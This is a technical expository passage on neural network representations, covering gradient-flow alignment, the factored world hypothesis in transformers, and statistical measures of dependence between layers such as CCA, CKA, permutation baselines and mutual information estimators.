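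Ji and Telgarsky tried one nonlinear network, the image classifier AlexNet. For each of its last three layers, they divided the weight matrix's largest singular value by its Frobenius norm, a ratio that is 1 for a rank-one matrix. The ratios were well above their mathematical minimum, but that minimum is a weak baseline. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer it is 0.016, while a matrix of independent random numbers of that size has a ratio of about 0.031. The ratio also describes one layer at a time, so it can't show whether neighbouring layers are aligned.

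Residual connections change what the law applies to. In a linear network where each layer adds W(k)h to its input h, the same derivation works with I + W(k) in place of W(k). With two scalar weights, the output is (1 + a)(1 + b) and gradient flow preserves (1 + a)² − (1 + b)². If a starts at 0.1, b starts at 0 and the target is 2, then a² − b² grows from 0.01 to about 0.06. So even in this simple network, the law does not link the sizes of what the layers add. A transformer is even further from the theory, because each MLP multiplies by two matrices before adding to the residual stream. Even without the nonlinearity between them, the conserved quantity would link only the two matrices inside each MLP.

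The original identity still applies within an attention head. The head's value and output matrices multiply each other with nothing nonlinear in between, so gradient flow preserves the same quantity for that pair (ignoring offsets), but this only couples parts of a single component.

The residual stream allows a different kind of coupling between distant layers. It can carry layer 3's output directly to layer 20, so the gradient for layer 20's input weights depends directly on that output. Training could therefore align these two layers without aligning the ones in between. None of the theorems above guarantees that it will, so researchers have had to measure alignment in trained transformers and in ResNets, which are image classifiers with residual connections.

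### The pressure to separate

Training may also keep parts of a network separate, and it can do this while coupling other parts, even in a linear network. A linear network that starts from what Wendin and Altafini call a "decoupled" point trains as a set of separate chains, one for each singular value that the data require. The weights at all depths within a chain depend on one another, but the chains don't affect each other.

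*Transformers learn factored representations*, the study by Shai and colleagues with five hidden processes, proposes a similar idea called the factored world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, transformers tend to represent independent parts of the process that generates their data in orthogonal subspaces, even when a representation with more dimensions would give better predictions.

A complete description of someone's beliefs about two hidden switches, each on or off, assigns a probability to each of the four combinations. These probabilities sum to 1, so the description has three dimensions. If the beliefs about the switches are independent, two numbers are enough, one for each switch. The three-dimensional representation is called joint, and the two-dimensional one is called factored.

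The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. Each of the five hidden processes in the experiments has a three-dimensional state, and beliefs about it vary in two dimensions. Five separate beliefs therefore need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The 432 tokens were arbitrary labels, so the labels themselves contained no information about the five parts.

The researchers trained the transformers, which had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, with Adam and no weight decay. They counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance in the final layer's activations. By this count, the factored representation needs 10 dimensions and the joint one needs 135. They then varied how the five processes were related.

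With independent processes, the count started at about 100, fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 11. These networks had a 120-dimensional stream, which is too small to hold the full joint representation, so this result alone could reflect a lack of space. But networks with a 480-dimensional stream also ended up close to the factored prediction.

**Conditionally independent processes.** Each process's behaviour depended on the outputs of the ones before it, but a perfect predictor could still use the tokens seen so far to keep a separate belief about each process. The count again fell to about 10, although the beliefs were correlated across the data.

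**Indecomposable data.** Finally, Shai and colleagues replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs insufficient. Suppose both switches are equally likely to be on or off, and a message arrives that both are on. If the message is as likely to be junk as genuine, the probability that both are on is 62.5%. Each switch has a 75% chance of being on, so two separate beliefs would imply only 56.25%. Separate beliefs leave out the fact that the message was either right about both switches or uninformative about both.

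At every noise level, from 0.1% to 50% of tokens, the count fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. It stayed near 10 with up to 5% noise. With 10% or more, the networks later spread into more dimensions, and their predictions improved. Even at 50%, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

### How strong is the evidence for factoring?

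A low dimension count does not prove that a network has separated the parts. The evidence that the independent processes have orthogonal subspaces comes from varying one process at a time, with the other four held fixed, and finding the directions in which the activations moved. The overlap between subspaces, measured in the two main directions for each process, fell sharply during training for all ten pairs.

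They also found that the five subspaces' dimensions added up to 14, while the subspaces together spanned 12, and interpreted this as approximate orthogonality. This is weaker evidence than the angles, because even matching counts would show only that the subspaces share no direction. For example, two lines at 45 degrees span two dimensions together but are not orthogonal.

The learned token embeddings also support this. They had only about 12 important singular values, the number needed to represent the five outputs separately, so factoring in these networks begins before the first layer.

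For the noisy data, however, the only evidence is the variance counts, with no comparable check of the angles. The early drop to 10 dimensions might have a more general cause. According to Wendin and Altafini, linear networks that start with small weights learn the largest singular values in the data first and the smaller ones later, so they pass through a low-dimensional stage even if their data have no separate parts. Shai and colleagues' networks briefly fell below 10 dimensions before settling, as expected if they learned a few strong patterns first. But the count came close to 10 at every noise level, which the factored world hypothesis predicts and a general preference for few dimensions does not.

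Recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, gave similar but less clear-cut results, so the effect may not depend on attention. All of these networks were small, and their training data was designed to have five parts. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that the hypothesis extends to larger models, but natural text has no agreed list of parts to check against.

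### Predictions to test

If the hypothesis extends to language models, coupling between directions should follow dependence in the data. Two quantities should share dimensions when the text so far leaves their values uncertain in a linked way, as the junk message did for the switches. If the quantities tend to occur together but the context settles each one separately, the model should keep them in nearly orthogonal subspaces with correlated activations. Researchers could test this by training the same architecture on two versions of a text, one with the link between the quantities removed. Any coupling that disappears when the link is removed must come from the data rather than the architecture.

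The early stage of training may also separate quantities more than the data warrant. Overlap between their subspaces would then be high in the untrained network because of its random weights, fall early in training, and rise again where keeping separate beliefs about the quantities leads to poor predictions. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss the dip and might show little difference in overlap.

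The predictions about depth are less certain. The linear theory suggests that alignment increases as weights outgrow their starting values, and that it is strongest between matrices that multiply each other directly. In a residual network, layers that are not neighbours may also align. Finding no alignment between two distant transformer layers would not contradict any of the theorems, since none of them covers that case.

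## Measuring linear dependence: canonical correlation, CKA and regression

The simplest way to test for statistical dependence between two parts of a network is to look for linear relationships. A researcher runs the network on *n* samples, such as tokens, and records the activations in parts A and B. The activations in A form an *n* × d_x matrix X, and those in B form an *n* × d_y matrix Y, where d_x and d_y are the numbers of dimensions in A and B. Row *i* of both matrices comes from the same sample. The measures below all start by subtracting each column's mean. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to directions in which the activations vary a lot.

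### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combination of A's coordinates and the linear combination of B's coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other. The idea is old: Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace it to papers from 1875 and 1936. The calculation has three steps:

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting the column means.
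2. Whiten each part, which means transforming its coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. For A, this means multiplying X by Σx^(−1/2), where Σx = XᵀX/(n−1) is the covariance matrix.
3. Compute the cross-covariance between the whitened parts, T = Σx^(−1/2) Σxy Σy^(−1/2), where Σxy = XᵀY/(n−1), and take its singular value decomposition.

The singular values of T are the canonical correlations. The first is the highest correlation that any combination from A can have with any combination from B. The second is the highest correlation among combinations uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on.

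For example, let *s*, *t* and *w* be independent signals with variance 1. Let A have coordinates (s + 2t, t) and B have coordinates (s + w, w). The highest correlation between any coordinate of A and any coordinate of B is 0.32. But subtracting twice A's second coordinate from its first gives *s*, and so does subtracting B's second coordinate from its first. The top canonical correlation is therefore 1, and the second is 0.

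Any invertible linear transformation of either part leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, because whitening undoes it. Swapping A and B doesn't change them either. Researchers can use CCA to check whether the two parts share any linear signal, however small that signal is within each part. Even if all the correlations are zero, the parts can still depend on each other nonlinearly, as with *t* and *t*². Detecting this requires other measures, such as mutual information.

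Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out that canonical correlations are also cosines of angles between subspaces. These subspaces lie in an *n*-dimensional space with one axis per sample, where each column of X or Y is a vector, and not in activation space. Two orthogonal subspaces of a layer's activation space can therefore have a canonical correlation of 1, as the first and third coordinates do in the (t, s, t) example.

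CCA can't measure dependence between parts A and B when A has too many dimensions for the number of samples. If A has as many coordinates as there are samples, linear combinations of them can reproduce any pattern of values across the samples, including B's. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that any measure unchanged by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every representation whose rank equals the number of samples.

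### SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA gives a barely active direction as much weight as the most active one, because whitening gives every direction the same variance. If A = (10s, t) and B = (10u, t), where *u* is another independent signal with variance 1, the parts share only their weak direction. If B = (10s, u) instead, they share only the strong one. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0 in both cases.

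Two variants from 2017 and 2018 were meant to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each part to the principal components that explain a fixed proportion of its variance, such as 99%, and then averages the canonical correlations between the remaining components. In the example, it keeps only the strong direction of each part, so the score is 0 when the parts share the weak direction and 1 when they share the strong one. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either part doesn't change the score, but other invertible transformations can, because they can change which components SVCCA keeps.

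Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but uses a weighted average instead of a plain one. In Kornblith and colleagues' formula, the weight of each canonical correlation is the sum of the absolute dot products between A's canonical variable (its combination, evaluated on every sample) and the columns of X. The weights come only from A, so swapping A and B can change the score. Rotating A can also change it.

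Both variants give an average, which is useful for judging whether two representations are similar overall. It is less useful for finding a narrow channel between two parts, because one shared direction among a hundred would hardly raise the average.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as an alternative to CCA for comparing networks, skips the whitening. Its linear version, for centred X and Y, is

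```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)
```

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of A and every coordinate of B (apart from a constant that cancels). It also has a second interpretation. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product between every pair of samples in A, YYᵀ does the same for B, and multiplying these two matrices entry by entry and summing gives exactly ‖XᵀY‖². CKA is therefore high when pairs of samples that are similar in A are also similar in B.

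CKA is symmetric and always between 0 and 1. Rotations and overall rescaling leave it unchanged, but stretching one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should have this sensitivity because gradient descent learns faster along high-variance directions, and because networks trained from different initialisations develop similar large principal components. In their experiments, CKA could match corresponding layers of such networks where the CCA methods failed.

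The same property is a weakness when testing for coupling. In the example above, CKA is 0.9999 when the parts share the strong direction and 0.0001 when they share the weak one, even though the weak signal is identical in both parts. A low CKA score therefore doesn't rule out a perfect dependence along a direction with little variance.

### Reduced-rank regression

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record from two brain regions at once. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, describe evidence that pairs of regions often interact through a low-dimensional channel called a communication subspace. The usual way to estimate it is reduced-rank regression, which predicts B from A through a limited number of dimensions *r*:

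1. Compute the ordinary least-squares weights, W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.
2. Run PCA on the predictions XW, and put the top *r* directions into a matrix V.
3. Project the weights onto those directions, giving WVVᵀ.

The columns of WV are the input axes, which are the patterns in A that the regression uses. The columns of V are the output axes in B. Wu and Pillow call the patterns orthogonal to the input axes "private dimensions" because they have no effect on B in the fitted model.

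Wu and Pillow warn that skipping step 2 and applying SVD directly to W gives a different answer. Suppose A has two independent coordinates with standard deviations 10 and 1, and B's two coordinates are half of A's first and all of A's second. The weights are 0.5 and 1, so a rank-one SVD of W keeps the second coordinate and explains 4% of the variance in B, while reduced-rank regression keeps the first and explains 96%.

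Invertible transformations of A leave the predictions unchanged because the regression weights adapt. For B, only rotations and overall scaling preserve the share of variance explained. The result therefore depends on which set predicts the other. If A holds (s, t) and B holds only *s*, A predicts B perfectly, but B explains only half of A's variance. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, draw the same contrast between regression and CCA, which maximises correlation instead of predictive accuracy.

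Regression doesn't show the direction of influence. It may predict layer 3 from layer 20 as well as it predicts layer 20 from layer 3, although influence in a transformer runs only forwards. Wu and Pillow likewise stress that the method is correlational. If A has the form (t, s, t), the data can't show which copy of *t* a later part reads. Ordinary least squares then has no unique solution, and the common remedy, a ridge penalty on large weights, splits the weight equally between the copies.

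A low rank can also come from the architecture. Each attention head in GPT-2 small writes to only 64 dimensions, so a regression that predicts one head's output never needs a rank above 64, even before training.

For the two versions of B introduced above, the measures give these values:

| Measure | Unchanged by | Symmetric | Weak direction shared | Strong direction shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
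| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map of either part | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | rotation, overall scaling | yes | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from A | overall scaling of A, any invertible linear map of B | no | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, overall scaling | yes | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Rank-one regression of B on A, variance explained | any invertible linear map of A, rotation and overall scaling of B | no | 0.01 | 0.99 |

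### The correlations that chance produces

The values in the table assume unlimited samples. With a finite sample, CCA finds sizeable correlations even between parts that are independent, because it can adjust so many coefficients to fit accidental patterns. For independent Gaussian (normally distributed) data, a result called Wachter's law describes how large these correlations become. As the dimensions and the number of samples grow in proportion, the largest squared canonical correlation approaches

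```
λ₊ = ( √(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)) )²        with a = d_x/n and b = d_y/n
```

If the two parts are independent and each has *d* dimensions, the top canonical correlation measured from *n* samples is about 2√((d/n)(1 − d/n)). For two 100-dimensional subspaces, this is 0.60 with 1,000 samples and 0.20 with 10,000. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 160,000 samples. For the full 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, 10,000 samples give 0.53.

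The limit is below 1 when the dimensions of the two parts add up to less than the number of samples, which *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) shows by rewriting 1 − λ₊ as a square. With 200 samples and two 100-dimensional parts, the limit is 1.

Chance correlations of this kind vary little from one sample to the next. A limit theorem in Bykhovskaya and Gorin's review predicts that the top correlation in the 1,000-sample case will average about 0.59, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. A researcher who repeated the measurement on fresh text would therefore get nearly the same value and might mistake the agreement for evidence of dependence. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that large correlations in high-dimensional samples do not imply dependence.

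Wachter's law also gives the 56-degree angle between random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, since setting d = 64 and n = 768 gives a cosine of 0.55.

Real dependence is distorted too. If the two parts have a single true canonical correlation ρ, a formula in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) predicts that its square will appear in the sample as

```
((1 − a)ρ² + a) ((1 − b)ρ² + b) / ρ²
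```

In the 100-dimensional example, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.65 with 1,000 samples and 0.515 with 10,000. With 1,000 samples, a true correlation of 1/3 gives the chance value of 0.6, and weaker correlations can't be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 samples, the detection limit falls to about 0.1.

As with learned subspaces, measuring on texts not used for fitting helps. The top correlation then scatters around zero when the parts are independent, but tends to be too low when they are dependent, because the fitted directions are slightly wrong.

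### Width and the permutation null

CKA has a similar problem, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call the width confounder. For independent parts whose coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, they show that the expected squared norm of the cross-covariance matrix is

```
d_x d_y / (n − 1)
```

If the activations in two parts are independent and standardised, each of the d_x d_y cross-covariances should be zero, but sampling error gives each an expected square of 1/(n − 1), and CKA sums these squares. For two 100-dimensional parts with 1,000 samples, the expected sum is about 10. With Gaussian data, CKA is then about 0.09 after normalisation, while the top canonical correlation is about 0.6, so each measure needs its own baseline.

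The inflation also affects parts that are truly related. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations with a fixed true CKA below 1 and prove that the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows with *n* fixed, regardless of the true value. One network can therefore seem more coupled than another just because it is wider.

Formulas like Wachter's assume particular data and preprocessing, so Gröger and colleagues recommend estimating the baseline by shuffling instead. The resulting distribution of scores is the permutation null:

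1. Compute the score *s* for the real pairing of samples.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that activations in A and B no longer come from the same sample, and recompute the score. Repeat this *K* times, with *K* at least 200.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, and take the value at the 95% point as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st smallest.
4. Compute the p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least *s*) / (K + 1).

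For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is then

```
max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )
```

The calibrated score is 0 for any raw score at or below the threshold, and 1 for a perfect score. If A and B are unrelated, it is above zero at most 5% of the time, provided the samples are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing is then equally likely. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with independent data, raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to samples, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero, even for data with many extreme values.

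However, a calibrated score changes with the number of samples, so it does not estimate the true dependence. In the earlier example, where the true canonical correlation is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.61 with 1,000 samples and 0.20 with 10,000. The calibrated scores are therefore about 0.11 and 0.39. Comparisons between two networks, or two checkpoints of one network, should use the same number of samples and the same subspace dimensions.

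### Depth and the best pair of layers

Searching for the most strongly coupled pair of layers adds another bias, the depth confounder. A 12-layer network has 66 pairs of layers, and a 96-layer network has 4,560. If the chance scores of all pairs were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the shallower network and 3.7 in the deeper one. Scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect, but the maximum still tends to grow with the number of pairs.

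To correct for this, the researcher has to repeat the whole search in every shuffle. In each shuffle, Gröger and colleagues apply one random permutation to all the layers on one side of the comparison, compute every pair's score, and record the maximum. They compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. Using the same permutation for every layer preserves the correlations between layers, so the shuffled search has the same effective number of comparisons as the real one. In their simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest calibrated score still produced inflated results.

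The same rule applies to other choices, such as how to divide a layer into subspaces. A researcher who tries several divisions and reports the most strongly coupled pair should repeat all of those attempts for each shuffle.

### Shuffling documents instead of tokens

Wachter's law and the basic permutation test both assume that samples are independent. Tokens from the same document are not independent, because they share a topic, language and style, and each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that their independence test works only when departures from this assumption are slight.

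Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 tokens from each of 20 documents. One coordinate in A records how formal a document is, one in B records how technical it is, and the two qualities are unrelated. Both coordinates are constant within a document, so the sample contains only 20 independent pairs of values. With 20 pairs, the correlation between unrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.23, so a correlation of that size would be unremarkable. But if the researcher shuffles all 20,000 tokens freely, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.007. A correlation of 0.23 is then more than 30 standard deviations from zero, and the test gives overwhelming but false evidence that the coordinates are dependent.

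Gröger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend restricted permutations that preserve the grouping. For text, this means shuffling whole documents. The researcher cuts the documents to the same length, then pairs all of A's activations from one document with all of B's from another, in their original order. The calculation still uses every token, but the null distribution reflects the number of documents, so adding documents helps much more than using longer ones.

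Shuffling whole documents still pairs the tenth token of one document with the tenth token of another, so any dependence that arises because A and B both encode position remains in the shuffled data. The test then shows whether A and B depend on each other beyond their shared encoding of position, which is usually the more interesting question.

### Which convergence findings survived

Gröger and colleagues developed their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that separate networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The evidence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with vision models on 1,024 images and their captions. However, the more capable language models were also wider and deeper, so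 both confounders biased the results towards the hypothesis.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models and measured how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability. For linear CKA, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely one representation can be rotated onto the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. These are large reductions, but Gröger and colleagues' statement that the trend "largely disappears" slightly overstates them, since a correlation of 0.45 remains for CKA. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance under both kinds of measure, so calibration weakened the trend with capability without removing the dependence itself.

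The trend did persist after calibration for measures based on neighbours. For each sample, mutual *k*-nearest neighbours finds the *k* closest samples in each representation and computes the fraction that appear in both lists. With *k* = 10, its correlation with capability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, regardless of the representations' width. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which samples are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

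Two later papers dispute how to interpret this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison mixed up two differences. CKA is global and uses distances or similarities, while neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each representation, which is the shortest network of links connecting all the samples, and calculates the fraction of links that two trees share. After the same calibration, this fraction still generally increased with capability. The trend flattened at both the local and global scales when the measures also required the distances to match.

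Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the neighbour agreement is local. Among only 1,024 samples, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may just be other vehicles. Koepke and colleagues kept the original samples as queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the agreement at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower figure is still thousands of times the chance level, which also falls as the collection grows, so calibration would not remove the remaining agreement. The researchers interpret it as agreement on broad categories but not on finer structure.

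These studies compare different networks, so they do not show whether distant parts of one network are coupled. However, they show that a statistically reliable result may not establish what kind of dependence exists, and that the answer may change with the number of samples.

### Chance is only one explanation

Shuffling breaks every link between the samples in A and those in B, whatever its cause. A score above the permutation null therefore rules out chance, but it doesn't distinguish dependence caused by training from dependence caused by the architecture. For example, two parts would score above the null if the residual stream carried content unchanged from one to the other, or if both encoded the current token.

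Canonical correlations and CKA can be high without any training. For example, if 1,000 random ten-dimensional inputs are fed into two separate random linear maps with 100 outputs each, both sets of outputs are reversible functions of the same ten numbers. After reduction to their ten active dimensions, they therefore have ten canonical correlations of exactly 1. After shuffling, the highest would be about 0.2. The population CKA would be about 0.9, compared with about 0.01 after shuffling.

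Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they fed shared Gaussian inputs to unrelated random networks. The ten-dimensional case shows that this doesn't hold in general, and the result presumably depends on details such as the number of input dimensions. The layers of an untrained transformer, which share an input and a residual stream, can also easily show significant dependence in a permutation test. Attributing the dependence to training therefore requires comparing against untrained networks and correcting for shared inputs, for example with deconfounded CKA.

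## Measuring any dependence: mutual information and synergy

Canonical correlation and linear CKA can miss a relationship as simple as the one between *t* and *t*². Mutual information covers dependence of every form, because it compares how often values of A and B occur together with how often they would if the two parts were independent:

```
I(A; B) = average of log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )
```

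Here p(a, b) is the probability (or density) of the pair of values a and b, and the average runs over the pairs that occur. The result is zero only if A and B are independent. It equals the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

In the earlier example of a gate that switches a random sign on and off, the correlation is zero. But if the gate is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mutual information is 1 bit, because the product determines the gate's value.

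Canonical correlations do not change under an invertible linear transformation of either part. Mutual information is also unchanged by nonlinear transformations that are continuous and one-to-one. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Beyond Normal* and use it to build test problems whose mutual information is known. A transformation that merges values can lower mutual information but cannot raise it.

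### The Gaussian formula and its bias

If A and B are jointly Gaussian, linear dependence is the only kind they can have, and the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, ... determine the mutual information:

```
I(A; B) = −½ [ ln(1 − ρ₁²) + ln(1 − ρ₂²) + ... ]   nats
```

A single canonical correlation of 0.6 contributes 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. One of 0.9 contributes 1.2 bits.

Real activations are not Gaussian, so the formula can be badly wrong. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles*, tested it on four low-dimensional distributions built by mixing and bending Gaussians, one of them shaped like an X. The formula captured no information in any of them. In another experiment, where the formula suited the clean data, replacing 5% of the measurements with outliers made it unreliable.

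Even for Gaussian data there is a large bias. The obvious estimate plugs the sample's canonical correlations into the formula, but chance makes all of them positive, and the formula adds up their contributions. For a small correlation, −½ ln(1 − ρ²) is about ρ²/2. If the parts are independent, the squared sample correlations sum to about d_x d_y/n, so the estimate comes out near

```
d_x d_y / (2n)   nats
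```

when the true value is zero. For two independent 100-dimensional subspaces and 1,000 samples, this is 5 nats, more than twenty times the contribution of a real canonical correlation of 0.6. The expression is only the leading term, and an exact calculation gives 5.6 nats. Fresh samples would give nearly the same answer, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 nats. With 10,000 samples the leading term falls to 0.5 nats, but for the full 768-dimensional stream of GPT-2 small it is still 29.

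This bias is easier to remove than the one in the canonical correlations. The formula depends on the data only through the determinants of three covariance matrices (A's, B's and the joint one). If the samples are independent and the data Gaussian, the average error in the logarithm of each determinant depends only on the number of samples and dimensions, so the bias is the same whether or not the parts are dependent. Subtracting the mean of the permutation null then removes it.

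### Why the true value can be infinite

Mutual information is awkward to apply to a trained network because the network normally processes an input without any randomness. Suppose A holds a continuous signal *t* with variance 1 and B holds *t* plus Gaussian noise. The mutual information is 3.3 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 6.6 bits at 0.01 and 10 bits at 0.001, and it grows without limit as the noise vanishes. An exact copy of *t* therefore has infinite mutual information with *t*. The same is true of *t*² and *t*, and of any two parts that share one continuous signal exactly. Under the general condition that Czyż and colleagues give, mutual information is infinite when the real pairs of values lie in a region, such as a curve in the plane, that independent parts would reach with probability zero.

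Text is discrete, so for a language model the mutual information between A and B is finite, but it is little help in detecting what training changed. If a million equally likely passages each produce a distinct activation in A and a distinct one in B, either activation identifies the passage, and the mutual information is log₂(1,000,000), about 20 bits. Random weights also tend to keep different passages distinct, so the untrained network has the same 20 bits.

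Researchers usually get around this by adding noise to the activations or sorting them into bins. A well-known dispute shows how much the choice matters. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks train in two phases, in which the layers first gain information about the correct label and then, for most of training, lose information about the input. They called this loss compression and credited it for good performance on new data. This fitted Tishby's information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest. To get finite values, they divided each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins.

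Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the compression came largely from the neurons' activation function, tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. For instance, a neuron with an input weight of 1 turns the inputs 1 and 2 into 0.76 and 0.96, which fall in different bins. If training raises the weight to 3, the outputs are 0.995 and 0.99999, which both fall in the last bin. The binned information has dropped, although the neuron still gives the two inputs different values. Networks with ReLU neurons, which do not flatten out at the top, generally showed no compression but still performed well on new data. In 2019, Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information well defined by building noise into the network itself. They traced the drops in information to activations of similar inputs clustering together, and argued that the binned estimates had been measuring this clustering.

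Anyone who measures coupling with mutual information must make the same choice about noise. If training doubles the size of all activations while the added noise stays fixed, each exactly shared dimension gains up to 1 bit, even though the relationship between the parts hasn't changed. The noise added to each part should therefore be a fixed fraction of that part's spread, and the fraction should be the same for the trained and untrained networks. Adding noise also removes the invariance that made mutual information attractive, because stretching a direction now makes its values easier to tell apart.

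An estimator can return a finite number even when the true mutual information is infinite. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) cites a theorem that no reliable lower bound on mutual information can exceed the order of log *n* for *n* samples, unless it assumes something about the distribution. With 10,000 samples, log *n* is 9.2 nats. When the dependence is very strong, the estimate will mostly reflect the sample size and the choice of estimator.

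### Nearest neighbours

The best-known estimator that assumes no particular distribution is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who introduced it in 2004. It works by counting neighbours:

1. For each sample, find its *k*-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in A and their distance in B.
2. Count how many samples lie within that distance in A alone (n_A), and how many in B alone (n_B).
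3. Average ln( k n / (n_A n_B) ) over all samples, with a small correction for the randomness of the counts.

With 1,000 samples and *k* = 10, suppose a typical sample has 100 neighbours in A and 100 in B. If the parts were independent, 1% of the samples, or 10, would be near in both. This equals *k*, so the logarithm is ln 1 = 0. If a typical sample instead has only 30 neighbours in each part, and 10 of them are near in both, the overlap is far greater than expected by chance, and the estimate is about 2.4 nats before the correction.

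KSG relies on distances between samples, and in high dimensions irrelevant coordinates can dominate those distances. Czyż and colleagues correlated two pairs of coordinates at 0.8 and filled the remaining dimensions with noise, so the true mutual information was always 1.02 nats. From 10,000 samples, KSG recovered about 70% of it when each part had 5 dimensions and 10% when each had 25. Two wide subspaces of a transformer that depend on each other through only a few dimensions would pose much the same problem.

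### InfoNCE and SMILE

Newer estimators train a separate neural network, the critic, to give a high score T(a, b) to activations that come from the same sample. InfoNCE uses batches of *N* pairs. For each a, it compares the score of the true partner with the scores of all *N* candidates:

```
estimate = average of log( e^T(a, own b) / mean of e^T(a, each b in the batch) )
```

The mean in the denominator includes the true partner, so the ratio can't exceed *N* and the estimate can't exceed log *N*. A batch of 128 caps the estimate at 7 bits, the information needed to pick one item out of 128.

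SMILE has no such cap. It takes the average score T of true pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^T over mismatched pairs. A few mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, so SMILE clips the scores used there to a fixed range. With this clipping, the estimate tends to be too high. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested both estimators on data with a true value of 8 bits. As the number of samples grew, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits and SMILE rose far above 8. A version that kept the critic's internal representations noisy and compact stayed close to 8.

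Critics also memorise a fixed dataset. The training estimate climbs past the true value with no visible sign, while the estimate on held-out data rises and then collapses. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop where the held-out estimate peaks, but report the training estimate from that point because they find the held-out one consistently too low. They then repeat the procedure on halves, thirds and so on down to tenths of the data. If the results lie on a straight line, they extend it to an infinite sample. Otherwise, they report that the estimation failed. Their argument for using the training estimate assumes that the critic is nearly optimal, so a test for coupling should also retrain the critic on shuffled pairs to see what the procedure returns when the dependence has been removed.

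### What the tests of estimators found

Abdelaleem and colleagues' main test resembles the problem of comparing two layers. Ten pairs of hidden variables shared 4 bits of mutual information in total. Two fixed random networks, one for each side, mapped these variables nonlinearly into 500 dimensions. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on the settings, and its estimates did not approach 4 when extrapolated to infinite data. InfoNCE with the full procedure gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 from 16,384. MINDE, which uses diffusion models (the kind of network that generates images), gave 131 bits in one version and 412 in another.

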